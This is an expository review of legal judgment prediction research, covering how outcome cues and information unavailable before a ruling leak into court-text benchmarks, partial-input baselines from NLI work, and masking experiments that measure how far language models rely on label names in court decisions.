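Medvedeva and McBride conclude that CAIL2018, ILDC and the human rights tasks in LexGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for legal language, are of little or no use for predicting future judgments. They know of no research in which progress on such a benchmark carried over to real cases. In the 2021 experiments by Medvedeva and colleagues, the transformer classifiers usually beat the simple n-gram classifier on the facts in judgments, but not on communicated cases. Someone who used the judgments to choose a forecasting system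 would therefore have chosen a more complicated one without improving the forecasts.

As a minimum, Medvedeva and McBride want a test set with no information from the judgments that the model has to predict. The training data can be less pure, because a program may learn something useful from judgments as long as its developers test it on earlier documents. The most dependable test, in their view, is to collect documents for cases that are still pending, wait for the court to rule and then compare. The drawback is the wait, which at the European Court of Human Rights can last years. Their checklist for developers starts with the user:

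- Who will use the system?
- What will they use it for, and at what stage of the case?
- Does the test set match the data this user would have at that stage?
- Does the user need explanations and, if so, what kind?
- What good or harm could come of it, for the people in the case and for the legal system?

The answers to the first two questions determine what counts as suitable data. Someone about to apply to the European Court of Human Rights has their own account and the decisions of the domestic courts, probably in their own language. A law firm has its written submissions. A communicated case could help an applicant decide whether to settle. Medvedeva and McBride give ADELE as an example of a mismatch. This website predicts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases from claims that users type in, but its developers did not train or test it on such claims.

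More recent work does not update the ratio of 12 to 171, but it describes a similar pattern. Kazun, reviewing 107 sources from 2004 to 2023, agrees that most researchers predict only in the weak sense. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, writes that research on the topic has exploded since the arrival of large language models, but that few people are trying to build models that use facts from before the decision.

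Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, has since exceeded the survey's maximum of 79 percent. A transformer fine-tuned on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data got 82 percent of cases right in the term that began in October 2024. That term had ended months before the article appeared in April 2026, so this was not the test on pending cases that Medvedeva and McBride recommend.

### The verdict is usually not in the text

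People often simplify the survey to the claim that the models just read the verdict. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, write that many of the papers use the text of the judgment, which includes the verdict, so the model has access to the answers. A reader objected when the same claim appeared in AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. According to this reader, the survey describes a subtler problem, in which the facts section should be an impartial recap but in practice favours the verdict.

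Medvedeva and McBride write that the systems mostly receive the facts section and only sometimes the court's reasoning. Some studies left statements of the result in the input, as happened in 2016, but the usual problem is that the court wrote the facts section with a decision in view. In an interview with AIhub, *Legal AI is a bit of a Wild West right now* (2024), Medvedeva said the systems are "predicting what the decision was rather than what it will be".

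Deleting the verdict from a judgment rules out identification, but it doesn't turn categorisation into forecasting, because the remaining text was still written after the decision. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark of UK Employment Tribunal cases, mentions the dispute over terms and chooses "prediction" over "classification" because it removes explicit information about the outcome and keeps only the facts and claims. Legal experts made predictions from the same facts and claims, which makes the comparison between people and models fair, but both may have benefited from the tribunal's hindsight.

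### What sorting decided cases is good for

Medvedeva and colleagues defend categorisation as a research tool. A classifier can help to identify the factors and arguments that matter to a court, and if courts are mostly consistent, the cases that don't fit the pattern might reveal inconsistency or bias. They concede that working out a judgment everyone already knows has no practical use, so the value lies in what the classifier based its label on. Bex and Prakken take a similar view in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* They argue that if such programs can be useful to a judge in a single case, it is through their explanations and not their predictions.

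Medvedeva and McBride reply that lawyers and their clients cannot learn anything about a future judgment from these outputs. Both sides can be right. A historian of the court may care which kinds of facts are associated with which results, and high accuracy is some evidence that the classifier has found a real association in the judgments. But that accuracy does not indicate a client's chance of winning a pending case.

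But the research uses are also less safe than they look. Suppose two prisoners in identical cells make the same complaint, and one wins while the other loses. An auditor wants the classifier to give both cases the same label, so that one of the rulings stands out. If the drafter emphasises floor space in the winning case and hours of exercise in the losing one, the classifier can label both correctly, and the auditor misses the inconsistency. The leak then raises accuracy but makes the audit worse. A search for influential factors has the same weakness, since a fact may carry a large weight only because drafters stress it once they know the result.

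The same problem affects explanations. Medvedeva objects that when a model highlights sentences in facts written after the decision, it explains something that was never a prediction. The judgment is the right input for studying the writing itself, such as how a court describes the same kind of event when the applicant wins and when the applicant loses. In such a study, the researcher wants to measure the slant that would spoil a forecast.

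## Which features a model may legitimately use

A historian of the Court may give a classifier a paragraph of a judgment that a lawyer awaiting the ruling may not use, so an evaluator can't tell from the words alone whether an input is legitimate. The same problem arises in all predictive modeling, and the definitions developed there apply to courts too. In these definitions, a feature is any piece of information the model receives about a case, such as a word count, a date or a judge's name.

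### What counts as leakage

Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target here is the court's decision. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the modeller's goal, which they insist on stating explicitly. If the goal is a forecast, a feature is legitimate only if the forecaster could observe it when making the prediction, a rule they call the no-time-machine requirement. To meet it, they recommend recording when each piece of data becomes available and giving the model only data available when the forecast is made.

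The rule appears as a formula in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026), a study of predicting students' results from the logs of online courses. In slightly simplified notation:

x = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t})

The features x may depend only on records dated up to the moment of prediction, t. That is, x = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t}), where R is the set of records about one case, τ(r) is the date of record r, and φ is any fixed procedure that turns records into features.

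Suppose an employer dismisses a worker on 3 March, the worker files a claim on 10 May, a colleague signs a witness statement in September, and the tribunal gives judgment the following February. If t is 10 May, the model may use the dismissal letter and the claim form. If t is the day before the hearing, it may also use the witness statement. It may not use the judgment's description of the dismissal on either date. Although the dismissal happened in March, τ is the date of the record, and the tribunal wrote that description in February.

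The formula also requires the modeller to filter by date before combining anything. The drafter of a judgment's facts section has already combined the claim, the defence and the evidence into one account. A researcher who deletes every sentence about events after 10 May is filtering too late, because the remaining sentences still depend on what the drafter knew in February.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the target that results from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship is absent from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the reported score is usually too high. They divide leakage into eight types, and the right-hand column below gives a court example of each.

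| Type of leakage | How it could arise with court decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No test set | The researcher scores the classifier on the cases it learned from |
| Pre-processing on all the data | The researcher copies rare "no violation" cases to balance the labels, then divides the cases, so copies fall on both sides |
| Feature selection on all the data | The researcher picks the phrases that best separate the labels, using the test cases too |
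| Duplicates | The same judgment is in the training set and the test set |
| Illegitimate features | The input includes a sentence of the Court's reasoning |
| Temporal leakage | The classifier learns from 2019 cases and labels 2012 cases |
| Non-independence | Two prisoners complain about the same cell, and one case is in each set |
| Sampling bias | The test covers only cases that reached a judgment, but the claim is about all applications |

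Most other forms of leakage come from how the researcher chose, copied or split the cases, and splitting them more carefully into training and test sets often fixes the problem. Illegitimate features are part of each case, so they remain however the cases are split.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't break this type down further, because deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the field. They ask researchers to specify which features suit the task and to justify the choice. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. They object that a model would not have this information about a new patient, and that if it did, the prediction would be trivial. The second objection would hold even if the information arrived in time, just as a lawyer who has heard the judge announce the ruling no longer needs a forecast of it.

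Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same two researchers, included 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Its entry for law reports pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers and lists illegitimate features, temporal leakage and non-independence. The number seems to come from Medvedeva and McBride's survey, since 156 is the total of 171 minus their 12 suitable papers and the three with private data. The 156 papers have designs that allow leakage, but the count doesn't measure how many points leakage added to each score.

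### Timing and reasons

People may object to a feature because nobody could have known it before the decision, or because it ought not to affect the result. A feature can be open to either objection, both or neither. The examples in this table come from an imagined employment dispute.

| | A reason for the outcome | Not a reason for the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available before the decision | The claimant's length of service | The judge's surname |
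| Not available before the decision | The court's finding that a witness was unreliable | The phrase "the claim fails" |

Length of service is clearly a legitimate feature for predicting unfair dismissal decisions. British law has long required a minimum period of employment before most workers can bring a claim, and claimants know when they started work. The judge's surname may also be known before the hearing, but it is not a legal ground for winning or losing.

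A judge's finding about a witness may be the reason the claimant lost, but before the ruling a forecaster has only the witness's statement and can at best guess what the judge will make of it. The phrase "the claim fails" states the result and is not a cause of it.

A forecasting model may use any information available before the decision that improves the forecast, even a legally irrelevant surname. For a test of whether a model can apply the law, legal relevance matters more than when the information became available. Law examiners routinely tell students which witness to believe, because the exercise is to work out how the law applies to those facts. A judgment's findings of fact can likewise be fair input for such a test, as long as their wording doesn't also hint at the answer.

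A shortcut is a pattern that yields the right label in the test data without the ability the test is meant to measure. The surname is therefore a shortcut if the researcher wants to measure legal reasoning, but ordinary evidence if the researcher only wants accurate forecasts. The phrase "the claim fails" is a shortcut for both purposes. The witness finding is an odder case, since a model that uses it may be reasoning correctly from information it should not have been given.

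Kapoor and Narayanan's category of illegitimate features covers that case, but their wording fits it awkwardly because the link between an unreliable witness and a lost claim is hardly spurious. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives a better-fitting definition, under which leakage includes the use of informative variables that are available during learning but missing once the model is in use. The paper compares this to shortcut learning, where a model learns unintended signals in its training data and then does badly on new data that lacks them. The damage is similar, but the repair differs because better legal reasoning would not help a model that is missing the judge's view of the witness.

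### Judges' surnames and the name of the state

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights using only the surnames of the judges on the case. Their average accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 75 percent from the text across nine articles of the Convention. They had balanced the labels, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, which puts the surnames 15 points above guessing and the text 25 points above it.

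The judges' surnames contain information about a case besides the judges' personal leanings, so a model's success with them doesn't show that those leanings decide a good share of cases. The Convention gives the accused state's own judge a seat on the chamber, so the list of names often identifies the state. Judges serve limited terms, so the list also indicates when the case was heard. The number of names shows whether a committee of three, a chamber of seven or the Grand Chamber of seventeen heard it. Committees handle issues that the Court has dealt with many times, which probably makes their results easier to predict. To isolate the effect of the judges' leanings, a researcher would have to compare different panels hearing similar complaints against the same state in the same period.

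The judges' surnames are also less available before the judgment than they seem. An applicant doesn't know who will sit. A lawyer near the end of the proceedings may have a good idea, but a list copied from the judgment is final and includes any late replacement.

A researcher can also introduce leakage by replacing each judge's name with the share of that judge's cases that ended in a violation. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) discusses this technique, known as target encoding, and the danger that the share used for a case includes that case's own outcome. The danger is greatest for rare categories. If a judge sat on only one case in the data, the share is either 0 or 100 percent and reveals the outcome. Computing the share only from earlier cases avoids this.

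Other features without legal relevance can help too. Chen and Eagel's 2017 model of asylum decisions used the weather and news trends, and its 79 percent accuracy was the highest among the 12 suitable papers in Medvedeva and McBride's survey. The weather on the day of a hearing is known that morning, but not months earlier, when someone is deciding whether to lodge a claim. Even a timely prediction may be of little use to lawyers. COHUBICOL warns that relying on predicted outcomes may encourage them to base their strategy on factors other than the legal merits.

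Researchers disagree about whether a model should use the name of the accused state. Chalkidis and colleagues trained their classifiers on both original and anonymised cases to test whether the models were biased towards demographic information. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling kept the procedure section, which names the state, in their best setups for Articles 6 and 8. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. Every applicant knows which state they are complaining about, and some states do have a worse record on particular rights, so a forecaster has no reason to discard the name. But a model that has learned only which states usually lose does not take into account anything else about the complaint.

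A baseline that uses only the state's name, with no trained model, can show how much the name contributes to accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test set has 100 cases against one state, of which 90 are violations, and 100 against another, of which 40 are. Predicting each state's most common outcome gets 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 right, or 75 percent, without using the facts of any case. A classifier that scores 78 percent is only 3 points better than this baseline, although it is 13 points above the 65 percent from always predicting a violation.

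### Who recorded the feature, and when

Many models of the US Supreme Court take variables from a database in which legal experts describe each case using 240 variables. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the experts fill these in shortly after the case. Katz and colleagues correctly predicted about 70 percent of the Court's decisions from variables that were, in principle, available beforehand. The ruling can still influence how experts code some such variables. They will name the same lower court before and after the ruling, but they may have to choose the main legal issue from three that the parties argued, and after reading the opinion will naturally pick the one the justices treated as decisive.

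The general problem is well known outside law. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, a checklist from the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) fellowship, includes data about events that happened before the prediction date but entered the database only afterward. Delay alone is a milder problem, since a late entry may still accurately record what people knew at the time. But a coder who has read the ruling may record something different. A researcher could measure this effect by asking a second group to code the same variables from the briefs alone and counting the disagreements. Forecasts published before the Court rules, as in the 2004 project on the Supreme Court, can't have this problem.

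Coding during the proceedings is harder to classify. Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a complaint about a lawyer's misconduct to an American bar association would lead to an investigation or be closed. Medvedeva and colleagues report these best scores, using an F1 average that weights each label by how common it is:

| Input | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Text of the complaint | 0.52 |
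| Text and metadata, such as the attorney's history | 0.55 |
| With allegation codes from the intake staff | 0.70 |

Staff assigned the codes before the outcome, so the bar association could legitimately use them, but the person writing the complaint could not. Part of the gain may also come from the staff's opinion of the complaint. If staff choose serious-sounding codes for complaints they think are serious, the model's prediction partly reflects a human forecast, and the software may not deserve all the credit.

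An ambiguous variable name, such as the "value of the claim" in one of the private datasets, can hide a leak. If a worker asks for £8,000 and the tribunal awards nothing, a dataset that stores the sum sought will contain 8,000, which reveals little about who won. A dataset that stores the sum awarded may contain zero or a blank, so a classifier could predict the outcome just by checking for a positive number.

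Phrases have the same ambiguity. "Unauthorised deduction from" wages is the name of a type of claim in British employment law, yet one audit flagged it as an outcome cue. A worker can write "I am claiming for an unauthorised deduction from wages" on the claim form, where the phrase is legitimate and may be informative, since some types of claim succeed more often than others. A tribunal can write that the employer "made an unauthorised deduction from wages", which means the worker won. Treating every instance the same way either removes the type of claim or reveals the verdict, so the evaluator has to look at the rest of the sentence and at who wrote it.

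### Questions that only a judge can settle

Collenette and colleagues (2020 and 2023) claim to predict rulings on the right to a fair trial without text classification. They use an abstract dialectical framework, which here works as a decision tree. The root is the outcome, the branches are the issues the Court considers, and the leaves are "base factors". The user answers questions about the base factors, and the program combines the answers using rules drawn from the Court's approach.

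A much simplified tree might have only two leaves, one for each of two rights that Article 6 gives a defendant: adequate time to prepare a defence, and the chance to examine prosecution witnesses. If the rule is that a trial was fair only when both conditions held, a user who answers that the defendant had too little time will necessarily get "violation". But whether eleven days was too little is what the parties were arguing about in Strasbourg. The answer belongs with the witness finding in the two-by-two table, because it is a reason for the outcome that nobody can give with authority until the judges do.

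Medvedeva and McBride conclude that the system can't predict anything until someone gives it part of the decision. They are right about forecasting, and the problem affects testing as well. If a tester answers the system's questions after reading the judgment, a high score shows that the system combines findings the way the Court does, which is a real achievement but not forecasting. Testing it as a forecaster would require lawyers to answer the questions while the case was pending, so that their misjudgements lowered the score.

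The tool could still help a lawyer who treats the answers as assumptions. The lawyer can enter "adequate time" and then "too little time" to see whether the point would change the result, and so whether it deserves a long argument in the brief. A text classifier that takes in the judgment's facts receives similar findings, but they are spread through ordinary sentences and no one has to type them in, so the classifier's dependence on them is much easier to overlook.

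### The forms an outcome cue takes

An outcome cue is anything in the input that reveals the decision. An explicit cue states the result and an implicit one only suggests it. These are the main forms, roughly from the easiest to find to the hardest:

- Stated result. "The claim fails" is an example, as is a sentence recalling that the Court has found a violation. A search for a few dozen phrases will find most of these.
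- Metadata. A careless script could include HUDOC's conclusion field in the input. Judges' names and the date are weaker hints. For the importance level that HUDOC attaches to a case, an evaluator would have to find out when the Court assigned it.
- Missing sections or document type. A gap where the law section should be can mark one label. So can the kind of document. If admissibility decisions all count as "no violation", any habit of phrasing peculiar to them would point to that label.
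- Evaluative wording. A drafter who writes that an official "failed to" answer a letter, where another would write "did not", may already have a breach in mind. No single word is conclusive, and the same words can come from a party's submissions.
- Selection of facts. As with the overcrowded cell, a drafter can hint at the ruling through the facts that the account stresses or omits, and a search for suspicious phrases will find nothing.

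A cue is leakage only if it would be missing when someone needs the prediction. Communicated cases contain implicit cues too. The Court's questions to the government often reflect how it has legally characterised the complaint, and the Court asks them only if the application has survived the first screening. A forecaster working from a communicated case may use these cues, because the Court published them years before the judgment.

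### Who uses the prediction, and when

According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, whether a feature counts as leakage depends on when the prediction is made, which population it is for and how it will be used. For the European Court of Human Rights, these three factors are enough to decide most of the hard questions about which features are legitimate. The table shows which features each of three users could have.

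| Feature | Applicant deciding whether to apply | Lawyer awaiting the judgment | Historian after the judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the accused state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rulings of the domestic courts | Yes | Yes | On request |
| The Court's questions to the government | No | Yes, if it communicated the case | Yes |
| The government's observations | No | Yes | On request |
| Names of the judges | No | Perhaps | Yes |
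| The Court's final account of the facts | No | No | Yes |

A dataset suitable for the lawyer would make a system meant for the applicant look more accurate than it is, even though every document in it came before the ruling. Allowing any pre-decision document is therefore too loose a standard when the user has to act early. The population of cases also matters, because most applications end with a single judge and never become communicated cases.

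For some tasks, a model may legitimately use anything in the judgment. Kapoor and colleagues observe that legal work such as summarising or sorting documents is relatively easy to evaluate, partly because the relevant information is in the input. Collecting the Dutch eviction rulings was work of this kind.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions on which researchers argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. For court data, the form would be most useful if it also named the model's user and the date of use, because researchers can't argue about whether a feature is legitimate without knowing both. Researchers fill in the form voluntarily, and readers can verify the answers only with access to the code and data.

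The judge is the most difficult user to provide for. Medvedeva and McBride oppose using these systems for judging, but say that anyone who built one as an experiment would have to give it what a judge has before ruling. That includes the testimony and perhaps the judge's impression of the witness. Once the judge has written down that the witness was unreliable, a model could use that finding to predict the result before the ruling. But by then the judge may have settled the main dispute, and the program would only be working out the consequences.

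## Whether the answer is in the text and whether the model uses it

When a model's input contains an outcome cue, the model could have taken the answer from it, but may not have. For example, a judgment may contain the phrase "the claim fails" while the classifier gets the right label from the events leading up to the dismissal. An evaluator can establish that a dataset contains a cue by searching the text or by training a program on the cue alone. To establish that a particular model relies on the cue, the evaluator has to remove or alter it and see whether that model's answers change.

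### Language tests with half of the question missing

The distinction became important in tests of natural language inference. In these tests, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise means the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). In SNLI, the best-known dataset, the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. If the caption is about two dogs running through a field, a hypothesis that puts the pets on a couch is a contradiction, but nobody could know that from the hypothesis alone.

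A program can often guess the label without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses only. It labelled 67 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. This worked because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words like "nobody" and "never" for contradictions and vague nouns like "animal" for entailments, and to make neutral sentences longer.

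A program that sees only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran one using only the hypothesis on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. On one of the six it scored 87 percent, above the best published result of 81 percent for models that saw both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling effectively ran a partial-input baseline on court data when they predicted decisions from judges' surnames with 65 percent accuracy.

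Models trained on such data do not necessarily ignore the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The strongest of three leading models scored 93 percent on the easy examples and 73 percent on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as a sign of heavy reliance on the giveaways, but the hard examples could also be hard for someone who reads both sentences.

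A better test is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI examples likely to contain giveaways and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, gave the new label 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42 percent of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The title is therefore a little too strong, but the model clearly used the premise most of the time.

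Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain that a partial-input baseline can't show whether the original model uses all of its input, because the baseline is a different model. Blanking out half of the original model's input isn't much better. The model wasn't trained on blank inputs, so its answer may change merely because the input is unusual. They instead replace the premise with one from another example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so a model that still answers "entailment" is probably not using the premise.

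They found that reliance varied mainly with the dataset, and that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, made less use of the full input as its prompt included more worked examples, even though its accuracy rose. Accuracy alone would have misled an evaluator. The swap is hard to copy for court decisions because a court has no label for facts that don't belong to the case, so an auditor of court data usually has to alter the suspected cue itself.

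A weak partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of SNLI in which each premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance on it, while a classifier that sees the full input can score 100 percent. The real SNLI has subtler cases. A hypothesis-only classifier got 70.1 percent, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6, although a word like "camera" doesn't help a person judge whether a boy is crying. Similarly, the name of the state and the date in a judgment may each be weak predictors of the result, but together they could identify a run of near-identical cases that all ended the same way.

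### Legal exam answers without the question

Current language models can exploit partial inputs in law without special training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine publishes for testing candidates for appeal-court judgeships. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was given the four options without the question, it picked the right one 38 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. In one question, the correct option lets a child under 14 make "minor everyday transactions", which is the wording of Ukraine's civil code, while a wrong option says "various" instead of "minor". Some knowledge of the law is enough to tell these two options apart without reading the question.

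A partial-input test shows what one particular program can extract, and a stronger program may extract more. To remove questions that could be answered without being read, Ovcharov showed Haiku only the options of each question in eight random orders and discarded the question if Haiku chose correctly five or more times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku scored 20 percent from the options alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52 percent on the same test.

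The exam study also shows that a model can score above chance without a leak. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29 percent without being given the question. It answered "A" to 92 percent of the questions, and "A" was correct for 29 percent of them. Ovcharov corrected for this by calculating the score that each model's preference for certain answer positions would produce on its own. After the correction, four of eighteen models still had a sizeable advantage, with GPT-5.6 the highest at 26 to 27 points.

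### Searching court decisions for the label

The text of a court decision may contain the answer a model is asked to predict. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine language models on decisions from the official registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The labels came from information the registries store with each decision, such as the type of court or the form of the document, so the researcher didn't have to label thousands of cases by hand. But a ruling of France's highest civil and criminal court opens with "Cour de cassation", so a model that has to name the type of court can copy it from the first line.

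The benchmark has five kinds of task: court type, document form, outcome, subject area and the legal provisions cited. Not every registry has data for every task. Excluding the citation task and a Czech task whose data has only one label, there are twelve combinations of country and task. The models received a prompt in the country's language and the first 6,000 characters of each decision, or 3,000 characters of the facts for the outcome task.

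To measure how often the text contained the answer, Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan as a no-model baseline. It searches the first 1,500 characters for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. On Dutch documents, where the task is to distinguish a court's ruling from an advisory opinion, the scan was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always choosing the most common label. On French court types, the figures were 84 and 33 percent.

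Part of the leakage came from how the data was collected. Every Lithuanian document had a court portal header showing the type of case, and removing the header cut the scan's score on Lithuanian case types from 75 to 49 percent. The remaining leakage is harder to remove because courts state their own names and the kind of document they are issuing.

Other legal datasets have the same fault. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that case descriptions in two datasets, one of them built from European Court of Human Rights cases, sometimes contained the number of the statute or article the model had to predict. The researchers replaced every number in the text with a fixed character. This removes the leak but also deletes dates, ages and lengths of detention, some of which a lawyer would need.

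### Removing the label names

The scan shows whether the answer is in the text. To measure how much the models rely on it, Ovcharov ran the same models again on the same documents with the label names masked. For each of the six tasks where the scan beat the majority baseline, Ovcharov listed the label names and their grammatical forms, such as the Polish "wyrok", "wyroku" and "wyrokiem" (judgment), and replaced them with a neutral placeholder. This changed six to ten words per document on average. When run again on the masked text, the scan scored at about the majority baseline or below it in all six tasks, which confirmed that the masking had worked.

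The table gives accuracy in percent. The model columns show the lowest and highest scores among the nine models.

| Task | Commonest label | Scan | Scan, names masked | Models | Models, names masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch document form | 50 | 96 | 51 | 99–100 | 52–100 |
| French court type | 33 | 84 | 33 | 99–100 | 92–100 |
| Polish judgment form | 33 | 66 | 33 | 67–74 | 57–71 |
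| Czech judgment form | 50 | 56 | 46 | 58–95 | 45–91 |
| Lithuanian case type | 25 | 49 | 25 | 73–99 | 50–96 |
| French judgment form | 21 | 45 | 17 | 54–78 | 31–74 |

Ovcharov compared masked and unmasked accuracy for nine models on six tasks, and accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 comparisons after a Holm correction. Each comparison used McNemar's test, which considers only the documents that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other, and checks whether they split more unevenly than expected by chance. The Holm correction accounts for the number of tests by applying the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and progressively looser thresholds to the rest.

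Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, fell from 99.8 to 52.3 percent on the Dutch documents, where always giving the same answer gets 50. Someone who had seen only the first score would have thought the model could tell a ruling from an advisory opinion. Claude Sonnet 5, a larger Anthropic model, stayed within one point of its original score on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the sixth, Czech judgment form. Each of the other eight models scored significantly lower on at least four of the six tasks.

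### Cues that the model doesn't need

On French court types, the scan scored 84 percent, but the median model lost only 1.1 points when the names were masked. Most of the documents contained the answer, but most models could do nearly as well without it, probably because they had other evidence, such as the layout of the opening lines or the type of case number. A high scan score is therefore a reason to run the masked test, which is still needed to show whether a model uses the answer.

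A model can have nearly the same accuracy after masking even if it used the masked cue in nearly every original document. It may copy the court's name when the name is there and work out the answer from something else when it isn't. Stable accuracy therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on the cue, which is what matters for predicting how it will do without it, but doesn't show how the model got its original answers.

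A large drop in accuracy can also have more than one cause. The placeholders make the text look odd, a problem Elazar and colleagues raise about deleting parts of an input. It would be useful to mask the same number of irrelevant words and measure how far accuracy falls. Ovcharov did find one side effect of masking. The scoring program reads only the first line of an answer, and Haiku more often wrote a paragraph when the label name was missing. On Lithuanian case types, its multi-line answers rose from 89 to 226 of 997, so part of its 18.7-point loss there comes from the format of its answers. On the Dutch documents, it nearly always gave a single line and still lost 33 points.

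### When a model scores no better than the scan

On Polish judgment form, the scan scored 66 percent and the models scored 67 to 74 percent. Masking the names lowered the scan's score to 33 percent, but the models still scored 57 to 71 percent. This contradicts an earlier version of the paper, in which Ovcharov concluded from the similar unmasked scores that the models were doing what the scan does.

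The scores probably coincided because of the three labels, which are order, judgment, and judgment with reasons, in equal numbers. A scan that finds the words for "order" and "judgment" but can't tell whether a judgment comes with reasons will classify two thirds of the documents correctly, which is almost exactly what it scored. The models also had trouble with judgments that came with reasons, so they scored about the same, though in a different way. The names still helped, since six of the nine models scored significantly lower without them, but they explain much less than the matching scores suggest. Comparing the two sets of answers document by document would be more informative than comparing totals.

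### Differences that leakage hides

Leakage can make models look alike, in addition to the usual concern that it inflates scores. On the Dutch documents, the nine models scored within 0.6 points of each other with the names visible, but their scores spanned 47.6 points with the names masked. Masking widened the gap between the best and worst models on all six tasks, for instance from 25.7 to 45.4 points on Lithuanian case types.

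Masking also changed which model led. Ovcharov counts a model as the leader on a task only if it beats every other model significantly. With the names visible, only two of the twelve tasks had a leader: Qwen3 235B on French judgment form and Mistral Large 3 on Lithuanian case types. With the names masked, these two models lost 11.8 and 10.0 points, and Sonnet 5 led the two tasks by 8.8 and 7.1 points. A court administrator who chose a model for either task from the unmasked scores would have picked the wrong one for documents that don't contain the name of their label.

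Leakage doesn't always hide a best model, though. No model led on any of the six tasks where the scan found nothing, and Ovcharov considers the near-equality there more trustworthy. The recommendation is to report the majority baseline, the scan's score and masked scores for several models of different strength for each task. Testing a single model isn't enough, because the Dutch task would have seemed sound with Sonnet 5 alone and worthless with Qwen3 32B alone.

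### Errors in the scoring and the labels

The scan and the masks rely on correct scores, and some scores in an earlier release were wrong. The scoring program compared the models' answers with Czech labels written without accents, so it marked "usnesení" wrong when the label was "usneseni". Five of seven models had answered in correct Czech spelling. Ovcharov had reported accuracies of 0.3 to 74.8 percent on Czech judgment form, and the corrected range for the same models was 69.8 to 93.1 percent. The correction also eliminated one model's apparent clear lead and the claim that the Czech labels made no sense to models without examples.

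The French judgment-form task has faulty labels because the registry files 112 ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation under "other". That category contains 165 of the 787 documents, and the models got almost none of them right. Much of the task's apparent difficulty therefore comes from how the registry files documents, which makes the low score as misleading as a high one can be. Examining which documents the models got wrong revealed this problem, which neither the scan nor the mask would have exposed.

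### How far the results apply to predicting outcomes

Most of these tasks involve identifying which court wrote a document or what kind of document it is, and a decision normally states both openly. Courts rarely put the result in the heading in the same way, and researchers who predict outcomes usually remove the ruling first. The losses on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how much a study predicting court outcomes would lose from the same treatment. The findings that do apply to such studies are about method, above all that one needs separate evidence that the answer is in the text and that the model uses it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) masks phrases that reveal outcomes in British employment judgments.

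The masks also left other cues in the text, such as the name of the office of the Procurator General at the Supreme Court, which issues every Dutch advisory opinion in the data. A model that knows Dutch institutions can still get nearly everything right, which is presumably how Sonnet 5 reached 99.9 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 99.5. These models may be better than Qwen3 32B at picking up indirect clues without being better at law. Ovcharov therefore treats masked accuracy as an upper limit on what a task measures beyond looking up names.

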